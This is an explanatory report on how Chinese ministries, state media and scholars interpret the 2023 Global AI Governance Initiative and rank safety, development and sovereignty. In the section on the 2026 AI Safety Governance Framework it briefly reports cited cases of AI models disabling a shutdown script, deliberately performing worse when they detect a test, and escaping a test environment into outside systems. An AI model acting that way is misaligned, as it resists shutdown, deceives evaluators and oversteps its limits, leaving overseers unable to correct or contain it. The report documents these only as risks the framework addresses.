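# Chinese official and scholarly interpretations of the Global AI Governance Initiative

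## What the Initiative says and how to tell which aim comes first

The Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) is a short policy text in which the Chinese government proposes how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence. President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's programme for infrastructure and trade links abroad. The text has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals. It is not a treaty, and it has no signatories, sets no deadlines and creates no enforcement body.

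Chinese ministries, newspapers and scholars focus on three aims when they explain the Initiative. One is safety or security, which are the same word in Chinese. Another is development, meaning both the technology's progress and each country's share in it. The other is sovereignty, which in these texts means a state's right to set its own AI rules, to have foreign AI providers obey its laws, and to be free from interference carried out using AI.

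Xi (2023) announced the Initiative in *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*, which listed eight steps that China would take to support the Belt and Road. The Initiative came under the fifth step, on scientific and technological innovation, alongside joint laboratories and visits by young scientists. Xi gave it only two sentences and spoke of "sound, orderly and secure AI development".

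The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the text the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the official English version, is time-stamped 15:14 on 20 October. The Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's copy of the Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), is time-stamped 15:12 on the same date. So the ministry probably issued the two versions together, and the English is unlikely to be a hurried later translation.

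China has submitted the Initiative to the United Nations twice. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang Jun (2023), then China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text, and the UN did so on 30 October. He filed it under five General Assembly agenda items: two on technology for sustainable development, and three on information security, biological weapons and the criminal use of information technology. Two years later, China (2025) submitted the text in Chinese and English, along with three newer Chinese-backed documents on AI, to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development that met in Geneva on 17 November. The English wording had not changed.

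### The eleven proposals

The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, marks the proposals with dashes. The numbers here are only for reference.

1. Develop AI for people. Human well-being is the goal, and the safety of society and respect for people's rights and interests are the premise. AI should also help with sustainable development, climate change and biodiversity.
2. Respect the sovereignty of countries that receive AI products. Providers should obey the receiving country's laws and accept its jurisdiction. Nobody should use an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's affairs, social system or social order.
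3. Develop AI for good, in line with applicable international law and humanity's common values. Countries should jointly combat its misuse by terrorists, extremists and cross-border criminal groups. All of them, major powers especially, should be prudent about military AI.
4. Recognise every country's equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. Share knowledge and open-source the technology. Do not form exclusive groups on ideological lines, and do not use technological monopolies or unilateral coercive measures to cut supply chains.
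5. Test and assess AI by level of risk, and practise agile governance, which means making rules in quick, adjustable steps. Developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build systems that others can audit, supervise and trace.
6. Gradually put in place laws that protect privacy and data security.
7. Avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or sex, from the collection of data to the finished product.
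8. Put ethics first, with guidelines, ethical review and clear lines of responsibility.
9. Work towards international consensus step by step and with many participants, while fully respecting the differences between countries' policies and practices.
10. Develop technology for governing AI, including AI that guards against the risks of AI.
11. Give developing countries a stronger voice and more help, so as to close the AI divide, the gap between countries in access to AI and in the capacity to govern it. Discuss, within the UN framework, an international institution to govern AI.

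The fifth proposal contains most of the material on technical safety, including risk-level tests, human control and traceability. The fourth and eleventh cover development, with provisions such as equal rights to develop AI, open source and aid for poorer countries. The second is the plainest statement of sovereignty, and the ninth adds respect for different national policies. These aims overlap. The fourth proposal bases its claim about development on the equality of states, and its phrase about social systems would fit equally well in the second.

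### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. Zhao (2026) distinguishes the two by the direction of harm in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, a proposal from Wuhan University to reform Chinese engineers' usage. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm that outside threats do to the system. A driverless car with poor perception is unsafe even if nobody attacks it, and the same car is insecure if an outsider can take it over.

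A single accident often involves both safety and security. In Zhao's example, an attacker gets past the signature check on a software update and changes the threshold at which a car perceives an obstacle. This breaches security and also invalidates the argument that the car is safe. Zhao warns that if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check the hazard analysis and never ask who might attack. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. The Initiative doesn't make this distinction. In policy texts, the thing that needs protection may also be a state or a whole society, a complication engineers encounter less often.

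*Anquan* occurs six times in the Initiative. The ministry's English version translates it as "security" or "secure" every time and never uses the word "safety". The right-hand column below is an interpretation from context.

| Chinese phrase | Ministry's English | Likely sense |
|---|---|---|
| 共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观 | vision of common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security | Security among states |
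| 发展和安全并重 | equal emphasis on development and security | Open: either or both |
| 安全性 (beside reliability and controllability) | more secure | A quality of the technology, so mainly safety |
| 社会安全 | social security | Protection of society, from accidents or from disorder |
| 数据安全 | data security | Security |
| 发展、安全与治理 | development, security, and governance | Open: either or both |

"Social security" is an unfortunate translation, because most English readers will think of pensions and benefits, for which Chinese has a different term. The use of "secure" to describe the technology also varies. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, which is among the papers China submitted in 2025, lists the same four qualities in Chinese, but its English version has "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The English wording alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the Initiative deals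 with security and ignores safety.

### What the English leaves out

The English version of the second proposal has two omissions, both about sovereignty. One is a clause on jurisdiction. In the Chinese text, those who provide AI to other countries should respect their sovereignty, strictly obey their laws and accept their jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖). Accepting jurisdiction is a further commitment, because a company can promise to obey a country's laws and still dispute the power of its courts and regulators to judge it. The clause also applies to Chinese exporters. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, includes it in its own translation as "accepting their legal jurisdiction".

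The second omission is the word "advantage." The Chinese text opposes using an advantage in AI technology (技术优势) to manipulate public opinion and interfere in other countries, which, taken literally, only a country or company that is ahead could do. The English text opposes using AI technologies for those ends, so it applies to anyone who has the technology.

In a smaller change, the English version of the fourth proposal omits both uses of "maliciously" (恶意), which the Chinese applies to obstructing other countries' AI and to cutting the supply chain. Before the Initiative appeared, Ambassador Zhang had told the UN that a "certain developed country" maliciously obstructed others, and the newsletter AI Safety in China identifies this as a common Chinese government criticism of the United States. The Chinese version therefore comes closer to naming an opponent than the English does.

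It is hard to say whether the ministry softened the English on purpose. A translator might have cut the same words to shorten the sentences, and the English still condemns exclusive groups and coercive measures. But the omissions all concern sovereignty or rivalry, and they remained when China submitted both versions in a single file two years later. The Chinese text is therefore the better source for judging how much weight the Initiative puts on sovereignty.

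### Four signs of a ranking

Few Chinese sources say outright which of the three aims they put first, but four signs help to infer it. These signs are a tool for comparing the sources, and neither the ministry nor any Chinese scholar proposes them.

An **explicit statement of priority** is the best evidence where it exists. The Initiative instead calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", which ranks neither above the other and does not mention sovereignty. Using this formula also commits a source to very little. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) wrote to implement the Initiative, repeats the formula as its first principle and continues with "Prioritize the innovative development of AI". Its next principle turns to preventing risks. A source that repeats "equal emphasis" may therefore still have a preference,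 and the reader has to look for other evidence of it.

Chinese policy texts often name one thing as the premise (前提) of an activity and another as its goal (目标). In the Initiative's first proposal, the activity is developing AI, the goal is human well-being, and the premises are the safety of society and respect for people's rights and interests. On a literal reading, AI that endangers society does not meet the first premise, however much it adds to growth.

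Making safety a premise ranks it ahead of development, which is hard to square with "equal emphasis". The ranking is limited, though, because safety can be a condition that development must meet without being its purpose. The premise is also the *anquan* of society, which an official might understand more as public order than as the reliability of a model.

Sovereignty is treated similarly in the ninth proposal, where the Chinese text makes full respect for national differences the basis for consensus among countries. The Initiative therefore makes the safety of society a condition for building AI and sovereignty a condition for making common rules. Development appears in the text as an activity and a right, but never as a condition for anything else.

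When a commentator has room for only three of the eleven proposals, the ones they choose help show which aim they put first. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson's summary of 18 October 2023, for instance, groups the proposals under development, security and governance, with no heading for sovereignty (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023)).

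The choice of what to include in the Initiative is a sign of which aim comes first, though the weakest of the four, since length and audience also affect what is left out. The Initiative uses the verb "oppose" four times: once against manipulation and interference, twice against obstacles to other countries' AI, and once against the theft and misuse of personal data. These objections mostly defend sovereignty and development. On safety, the Initiative calls for steady improvement from developers but specifies no level of risk at which they should stop.

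A **"bottom line" (底线)** is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever else is at stake. In the same speech to the UN, Zhang said that "safety is the bottom line that must be upheld", and asked that humanity be able to press a stop button at critical moments. The Initiative never uses the phrase, so a later commentator who calls safety or sovereignty the bottom line is being firmer than the text. Like a premise, a bottom line is a limit and not a purpose, so a source can consistently treat safety as the bottom line and development as the main task.

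These signs only partly show which aim the Initiative puts first. Its declared position gives development and security equal weight, the wording of its first proposal allows the safety of society to block other aims, and its objections tend to favour development and sovereignty. Commentators can therefore quote the text accurately in support of different priorities.

### How much authority each source has

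How much weight a Chinese statement carries depends on who issues it. Swaine's *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* (2012), drawing on the China analyst Alice Miller, ranks sources by the issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy: Government and Party statements, then Foreign Ministry statements, then statements by its spokesperson, then the daily press briefing. Editorials in the People's Daily represent the views of the Party's Central Committee. Columns under collective pen names such as Zhong Sheng (钟声, which sounds like "voice of the centre") rank lower. Swaine at first called them quasi-authoritative but later, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), judged them "at best" a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives them more weight, treating Zhong Sheng's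 2025 commentaries as a platform for the Party's view.

A scholar's signed article has no official authority, even if the state pays the scholar's salary, but the scholar may still have influence. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), for example, describes Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. A research report represents the views of the institutes that put their names to it. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024) lists fifteen institutes, including the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank on foreign and security policy, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which works under the industry ministry. No ministry is on the list, so the report is good evidence of what state-linked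 experts could agree on but much weaker evidence of what the government has decided.

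## How ministries and the People's Daily explain it

The Foreign Ministry posted its spokesperson's summary of the Initiative at 13:52 on 18 October 2023, within hours of Xi's speech. The summary reduces the eleven proposals to five "core components". The ministry also tied the Initiative to three of Xi's broader programmes, the Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives. The components correspond to the numbered proposals as follows.

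| Core component | Proposals it draws on | What the ministry left out of them |
|---|---|---|
| People-centred AI for the good of humanity | 1 and 3 | The safety of society as a premise; misuse by terrorists; military AI |
| Mutual respect and equality, with no exclusive groups | 4 | Open source; technological monopolies; cuts to supply chains |
| Testing and assessment by level of risk | 5 | Agile governance; human control; traceability |
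| Norms by consensus, and talks on a UN institution | 9 and 11 | Little of substance |
| Help for developing countries | 11 | A stronger voice for them |

The ministry left out the second proposal, on obeying other countries' laws, and the specifics on privacy, bias, ethics and technology for governing AI.

The ministry's short answer had to omit parts of the initiative, but the omissions are uneven. It kept the objection to exclusive groups, which applies to the United States and its allies. It dropped several clauses that would also bind China, including an exporter's duty to accept foreign jurisdiction, the call on major powers to be prudent about military AI, and the protection of personal data. Avoiding obligations on China can't fully explain the omissions, because the ministry also dropped the complaint about manipulation and interference, which Chinese diplomats often make. On sovereignty,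 it kept only respect for different national policies, from the ninth proposal.

### Two officials at a Beijing seminar

Global Times' *China-proposed Global AI Governance Initiative receives positive feedback* (2023) reports that officials from two other bodies discussed the Initiative at a seminar in late November 2023. Liu Bochao of the industry ministry called common development "the foundational step for AI governance cooperation" and asked how countries that already face barriers and mistrust while developing AI could go on to govern it jointly.

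Liu's argument goes further than the Initiative, which never makes development a condition for anything else. It also implies that Washington must act first, because a country that restricts technology exports would be holding up joint rules on safety. Arms control is a counterexample, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while withholding technology from each other. Liu nevertheless welcomed the government talks on AI that the Chinese and American leaders had just agreed to hold, and invited American multinationals to set up research institutes with Chinese partners.

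Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration said some developing countries had praised the Initiative because they did not want a few developed countries to write the rules for everyone. Gao also said that Chinese authorities draw clear "red lines" in domestic regulation and are not trying to stop new technology. Over 30 Chinese large models had completed the regulator's filing process by then, and Gao argued that the rules gave start-ups certainty.

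The officials' emphases partly reflect their institutions' jobs. The industry official spoke of growth, the regulator spoke of limits, and each drew examples from their own work. But an internet regulator has no particular responsibility for giving developing countries a voice, and Gao defended the red lines as good for business. Both officials seem to have started from a common diplomatic position and added examples of what their own institution does. One newspaper's quotes from two speakers at one event are weak evidence for any stronger conclusion.

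### The summer of 2026 and the new organisation

By mid-2026 spokespeople were describing the Initiative as one of several Chinese projects. On 5 June the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning, asked about the global AI race, said that major countries should not own AI. She grouped the Initiative with the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and the planned World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026) gives their "core aim" as consensus, cooperation and an open, non-discriminatory environment for developing AI, a list that does not include safety.

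On 17 June the State Council Information Office, the government's press office, published the white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. Its subject is the Global Governance Initiative, which has a similar name to the AI initiative but is a wider Chinese programme for reforming international institutions. At the launch, a planning official again talked about AI programmes and a diplomat about principles. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the state planning agency, listed training for developing countries, open source and work through the BRICS group of emerging economies, and rejected technological monopolies, according to China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of "safe, inclusive, and beneficial" development, according to *China outlines next steps for advancing Global Governance Initiative* (2026),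 a report on the state portal China.org.cn.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Besides China, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as signatories. The agreement tasks the organisation with promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and thereby promoting its healthy and orderly development, which makes safety a means to good development in this wording.

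It is debatable whether the new organisation is the one meant in the Initiative's eleventh proposal, which calls for talks on an international body within the UN framework. The new organisation is an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its members commit themselves to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing, but neither fact makes it part of the UN. Chinese officials avoid the difficulty by supporting both the UN, which they call the "main channel", and the new organisation, which they invite countries to join.

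Xi opened the World AI Conference the next day with the most authoritative restatement of China's position since 2023. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) made four observations, in this order: openness and innovation-driven development, risk and human control, mutual learning between civilisations, and global governance. The order is only weak evidence that openness and development are the priority, but Xi's pledges also suggest this. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

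Xi's second observation is also the clearest example of the two meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security", leading to different demands. He asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. In the next sentence, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He therefore wants stricter control over what AI systems do, and fewer restrictions that states place on each other in the name of their own security. A commentator can consistently support both positions only by distinguishing the two meanings.

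### The safety framework as implementation

China's most detailed official work on technical safety is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 publishes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It was first issued on 9 September 2024 and revised on 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026. The official announcement in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes the 2025 version, like the first, as implementing the Initiative.

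The Framework is not binding law. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compares the 2024 version to a declaration and the 2025 version to an instruction manual, with over 30 measures for the stages from research to use. All three versions divide risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from using it, and indirect effects on society, such as lost jobs or AI that escapes human control.

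The 2026 version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, gives much more attention to loss of control. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risk, and includes an appendix on managing AI agents.

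Like the 2024 version, one sentence in the 2026 version puts equal emphasis on development and safety but favours innovative development, which it calls the "first priority" (第一要务). Yet it also makes preventing risk both the starting point and the end point (出发点和落脚点). The first principle is more informative about how to balance the two. Developers should have room to make mistakes and correct them, for instance in regulatory "sandboxes", where they can try out products under supervision. But the authorities should hold to a safety bottom line and act promptly against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security or human survival. So safety limits development, as in the Initiative's first proposal.

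TC260's list of inherent risks includes the supply-chain risk from export controls and other unilateral measures that "maliciously" cut off supplies of chips and software. The Initiative's fourth proposal treats cutting supply chains as a wrong done to other countries' development, while the Framework puts the same complaint under *anquan*, here clearly in the sense of security. Including this entry in a count of the Framework's risks would therefore overstate China's concern for technical safety.

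The 2026 version also shows how official bodies adopt Xi's language. Xi's July speech posed four questions about living with AI, and two months later TC260 promised in its preface to look for answers to the four "questions of the times". TC260 also repeated Xi's call to strengthen risk awareness and his list of measures (laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response). The next day, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson used Xi's pairing of "inherent and secondary risks". Such sources are therefore good evidence of what the leadership has approved and when the wording changes.

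These official explanations are much weaker evidence of what officials argued about beforehand, or of which aim officials put first when money or a market is at stake. Because the three texts share a source, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence. Geopolitechs describes intense debate among Chinese academics and a much more cautious government, but none of that debate appears in a spokesperson's answer.

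### What the spokesperson said when asked

The ministry made its firmest statement on safety on 15 September 2026. Some American technology leaders had called for AI development to slow down, and Bloomberg asked how China judged the risks, including the use of AI to make biological weapons. As recorded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Guo repeated the equal-emphasis formula and cited the new Framework. He also said that China was "holding on to the bottom line of security", which is firmer than the wording of the 2023 text, and called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control".

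Guo said less about the two specific points, biological weapons and a slowdown. He answered the question about biological weapons with a general promise to prevent abuse and misuse, and he asked for better regulation but did not address the idea of a slowdown. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) took its headline from the end of his answer, where he said that no country or company could solve the problem alone. Xinhua's English-language readers would therefore have seen the point about multilateralism before the one about loss of control.

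Two weeks later a foreign reporter asked whether China was adjusting its position, and whether a dialogue with the United States could be enough for global governance. At a recent summit, the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, with a channel for AI-related emergencies. In the full question, which appears in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the reporter said that China had long favoured a broad multilateral approach, that the United States wanted something narrower on safety and early warning, and that the new dialogue looked more like the American idea.

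Guo answered neither part directly. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he reaffirmed the UN as the main channel and called the talks with Washington a path towards "AI for good and for all". The dialogue is probably less of a departure than the reporter implied, because the two governments had agreed on talks within about a month of the Initiative's launch in 2023. But the emergency channel suggests that Beijing will handle some safety problems directly with its main rival while arguing for universal rules elsewhere.

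On 26 October, just after China published a progress report on its 2024 action plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs discussed capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries build and govern AI themselves. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026), Guo called for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty" and said each had a right to the basic capabilities for independent AI development. He also invited more countries to join the new organisation.

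The Initiative's second proposal concerns legal sovereignty, but Guo explained sovereignty through capacity, which makes it nearly the same thing as development. This suits a country that exports AI, because supplying models and training then counts as supporting the buyer's independence. Whether the buyer becomes independent or only replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one depends on what it can run and repair without help. The progress report treats access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal, which is at least the right test.

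Guo's emphasis closely followed reporters' questions. Bloomberg asked about biological weapons, while the state broadcaster CCTV asked about capacity-building. On 14 September, CCTV's international arm, CGTN, asked the question that led Guo to discuss Xi's plans for an open-source AI community among the BRICS countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). State media plausibly tend to ask about what the ministry wants to discuss, though this is hard to prove. If they do, the ministry prefers to talk about development but is prepared to answer questions about safety.

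### Commentaries in the People's Daily

The People's Daily publishes its longer explanations under collective pen names. Geopolitechs' *Proactively Engaging in and Leading the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which reprints the He Yin (和音, "harmonious sound") column of 3 April 2024, describes He Yin as a column on international affairs, approved by the paper's editorial board and meant to promote Xi's thought. The year is inferred from the column's reference to "nearly half a year" since October 2023.

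He Yin argues that China is able to lead global AI governance and that doing so will help AI develop. He Yin says the basic purpose of governance is to prevent risks and make full use of opportunities, not to restrict development, and opposes those who build a "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), the phrase American officials used for strict controls on a few key technologies. Development gets the most emphasis, followed by sovereignty, which here means every country's equal right to develop AI and take part in making rules. The column never mentions obeying a host country's laws. Safety gets the least emphasis, since He Yin endorses preventing risks but names none.

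People's Daily (2024) is an unsigned article published on 9 July 2024, after that year's World AI Conference. It treats the conference as a step in implementing the Initiative. It also cites a UN resolution on AI capacity-building, which China led and over 140 countries supported, as proof that "small yard, high fence" and exclusive blocs are against the trend of the times. The resolution's support doesn't prove this, because a country can support training and aid without holding any view on American export controls. The article puts development first, then equal participation, and mentions safety only as one adjective in a list. It repeats He Yin's description of the Initiative as China's fundamental guidance and a public good for the world, so it adds little independent evidence.

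He Yin wrote about the subject again in May 2025, after China and Zambia had hosted a meeting on capacity-building at the UN. *高举全球人工智能公平普惠发展的旗帜* (2025) points out that 2.6 billion people still had no internet access in 2024, and quotes the Initiative's eleventh proposal on the voice of developing countries and the AI divide.

The sharpest of these commentaries appeared on page 3 on 14 July 2026, three days before Xi's speech, under the pen name Huan Yu Ping (寰宇平, which sounds like "commentary on the world"). Huan Yu Ping (2026) contrasts "oil thinking", which it says leads to blockades because it treats data and computing power as scarce goods to keep from others, with "water-flow thinking", which treats AI as a public good that should reach everyone. The column says "certain countries" use governance to protect their own competitive advantage, without naming them, but it almost certainly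 means the United States and its partners.

The water metaphor fits published software, which many countries can use at once, but not computing power, because a chip that one country uses is not available to another. Computing power is also scarce, and the column itself reports that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. China's offer of open-source models therefore addresses only part of the shortage that Huan Yu Ping describes.

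The column also uses stronger language than the Initiative itself. It presents the Initiative as opposing the use of AI to seek hegemony and form "small circles", the usual Chinese term for closed groups of like-minded states. The Initiative objects to exclusive groups and technological monopolies but uses neither "hegemony" nor "small circles". Readers who know the Initiative only through the newspaper would think it more openly anti-American than it is.

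Huan Yu Ping takes risk seriously at first, quoting the UN Secretary-General on AI's possible harms and a UN scientific panel on the dangers of fast, unregulated deployment. The column then says that keeping AI under human control is a matter of development philosophy and governance rules, not a purely technical one. It proposes sharing technology, giving the UN a larger role and helping developing countries, none of which would make a model easier to control. Its first priority is access, followed by an equal part in rule-making and then safety, which it presents as a reason for urgency.

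An earlier column under the same pen name, Huan Yu Ping, gave safety much more prominence at the turn of 2024. *加强人工智能治理 世界必须携手面对* opened with the need to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, then turned to disinformation and harm to individuals' rights. The occasions differed, since the earlier column looked back on the year chatbots reached the public and the later one prepared readers for a conference and a new organisation that China wanted other states to join. Two columns can't establish a trend. But the Framework became more specific about loss of control over the same period, so the newspaper's change in emphasis probably reflects what China wanted to tell foreign governments more than any loss of interest in safety at home.

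## How Chinese policy scholars read the text

Scholars are freer than spokespeople to say which aim they think matters most. Between January and June 2024, the China Social Sciences Network, a website run by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published five interpretations of the Initiative. Backer (2024), in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]* reprinted all five in Chinese, with an English translation that Backer calls crude. The Chinese text is more reliable. For example, Lu Chuanying denies that China wrote the Initiative to be different (立异), which the English mistranslates as "innovate".

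| Author | Post at the time | Date and form | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu Chuanying | Researcher, Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | 23 January, essay | Development and security depend on each other, with a slight lean to development |
| Quan Yan | Professor of journalism and communication, Guangdong University of Foreign Studies | 1 February, interview | Fairness, which is closest to development |
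| Li Yan | Executive director of CICIR's technology and cybersecurity institute | 11 May, edited remarks | A balance of security and development |
| Lang Ping | Head of national security research at the Academy's Institute of World Economics and Politics | 17 May, interview | Safety and security |
| Fei Yanying and Zhao Kai | Professor of public administration and doctoral student in Marxism, Dalian University of Technology | 19 June, newspaper essay | Sovereignty as the limit, with development and security balanced inside it |

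### Risk prevention as the main purpose

Lang Ping ranks the Initiative's aims most clearly, arguing that its main purpose is to prevent ethical and security risks and that governance is possible only on the basis of security. Six months earlier, Liu Bochao of the industry ministry had taken nearly the opposite view, calling common development the first step. The Initiative only partly supports Lang's reading. Its introduction calls on countries to prevent risks together, but the goal in its first proposal is human well-being, and the equal right to develop AI, which it also affirms, has little to do with risk.

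Lang treats how a country makes its own AI policy as a sovereign matter outside the Initiative, which concerns global governance. But Lang also wants countries to combine their policies into a unified standard, which goes further than the ninth proposal's consensus with respect for differences. Lang doesn't say which should prevail if a national policy conflicts with the standard.

Most of the interview is about how to sort risks, starting with motive. Lang thinks technical precautions are enough for unintended harm but not for deliberate harm. Sorting by motive resembles the engineers' distinction between safety and security, and it usefully separates a model that invents a fact from a person who uses the model to write fake news. But Lang's rule about remedies is too simple, because access controls are technical and make deliberate misuse harder, while many accidents come from bad management.

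Lang also separates objective threats from subjective (主观) ones. The objective threat is what the technology can do, which is much the same for every country. The subjective threat depends on a country's ability to protect itself, so a capable country may not see a challenge where a weaker one does. Lang concludes that countries should build up their capability, and can then embrace risk instead of fearing it.

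However, a weak country's fear is often accurate. An automated cyberattack will do more damage in a country with few people who can detect it, so part of what Lang calls perception is real vulnerability. This strengthens the argument for capability, because helping poorer countries also improves safety. The argument is less convincing for loss of control, because the most capable countries are also building the most dangerous systems, and their confidence could be part of the problem.

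Perceptions of risk also affect diplomacy. Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University argues in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism") that actors who judge risk differently will also differ in their precautions and their willingness to cooperate, which makes friction more likely. Dong Ting (2025) of Tsinghua University argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?") that states and companies promote accounts of risk that suit their own interests. If so, countries will find it hard to agree on which threats belong in Lang's objective category.

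Lang was more pessimistic by late 2025. In *Progressos, desafios e papel da China na governança global da inteligência artificial*, Lang (2025) still describes risk prevention as a goal all countries share, but says national security is the current priority and that governments often put competitiveness and deterrence first, which weakens their interest in common rules. Lang suggests that AI's threat to national security could exceed that of nuclear weapons.

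This analysis should apply to China as well, but Lang's examples of governments loosening rules or racing for leadership come from the United States and Europe. Lang presents China as a country that helps lead global governance. Lang's summary of the Initiative also leaves out the duty to obey a host country's laws, as the Foreign Ministry's did in 2023.

### Does mutual dependence amount to a ranking?

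Li Yan says that AI governance means balancing security and development. Li says more about security, which covers both the technology's own safety and the ethical problems it raises. Li wants officials and experts to specify the risks separately for the technology, its applications, the rules and society as a whole, and to treat unpredictable risks as high risks. Li also wants government departments to provide standards, technical evaluation and rules on content while staying flexible.

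Li counts the AI divide and a new gap between North and South among the risks raised in the Initiative. On this reading, unequal development is also a security problem, so helping poorer countries serves both development and security and makes the two easier to balance. The warning against a winner-takes-all outcome follows from this. Li says that the strong should not simply stay strong and that only common development can benefit humanity. But Li doesn't discuss cases where the two aims conflict, such as an open-source model that helps both a poor country's start-ups and criminals.

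The balance also depends on what Li means by *anquan*. In *人工智能与国家安全* ("Artificial Intelligence and National Security"), also from 2024, Li Yan asks how AI affects national security and how a state can build the capacity to protect itself. Balancing *anquan* against development may require developers to slow down if the word means safe technology, but to speed up if it means a strong state.

Lu Chuanying gives the most exact account of how security and development relate. Lu calls security the premise of development, because a country without it can lose what it has gained, and development the guarantee of security, because regulators who fall behind the technology cannot govern it. Lu thus treats each aim as necessary to the other, without ranking them.

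Lu's next sentence leans towards development. It describes governance as making AI safe and increasing human welfare "on the basis of always maintaining the development process" (在始终维持发展进程的基础上), so regulators may pursue safety only in ways that keep development going. Taken literally, this would rule out a general pause, and it fits poorly with Ambassador Zhang's request for a stop button. But Lu may only mean development in a broad sense, which would allow halting one dangerous system. Lu mainly argues that safety and development depend on each other, and the lean towards development matters only when they conflict.

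Zhang Dongdong (2024), a lecturer in Marxism at Dalian Maritime University, uses a similar three-part structure. *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("The three global initiatives and a new approach to global AI governance") interprets global AI governance through Xi's three broader programmes and identifies a "deficit" in global governance corresponding to each.

- The **development deficit** is that rich countries receive most of the gains from AI and write most of the rules.
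- The **security deficit** is that countries disagree about which dangers come first. Some worry about losing control of future systems, others about discrimination, surveillance and data leaks now. They also lack common definitions of terms such as autonomous weapons.
- The **civilisation deficit** is a lack of shared values for AI, which Zhang Dongdong blames largely on Western governments that present their own values as universal.

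Zhang Dongdong calls development the material foundation for security and civilisation, security the fundamental premise for development and civilisation, and civilisation the spiritual support for development and security. Zhang later calls development the root of global AI governance, but also says safety is the first thing to consider from design to operation. Zhang responds to the dispute over whether innovation or safety regulation should come first by saying that policy should balance everyone's interests, which does not resolve it. Zhang does not identify a separate sovereignty deficit, and places much of what other scholars call sovereignty, such as freedom from another country's political values, under civilisation.

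Zhang Dongdong relies on academic literature and policy documents. This evidence supports the argument about a security deficit well, because the documents show that governments worry about different things. It gives weaker support to the claim that developing countries take no real part in governance, which needed some count of who attends, votes and drafts.

### The case against "small circles"

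Lu names the groups that Chinese officials usually leave unnamed. They include two defence groups, the AI Partnership for Defense and AUKUS (the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States). Lu also lists the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a US–India AI initiative, and the Freedom Online Coalition's working group on AI and human rights. The coalition is a group of governments that promotes internet freedom. Lu says all of these groups are highly exclusive and competitive, and that the thinking behind them will magnify AI's risks and hold up global governance.

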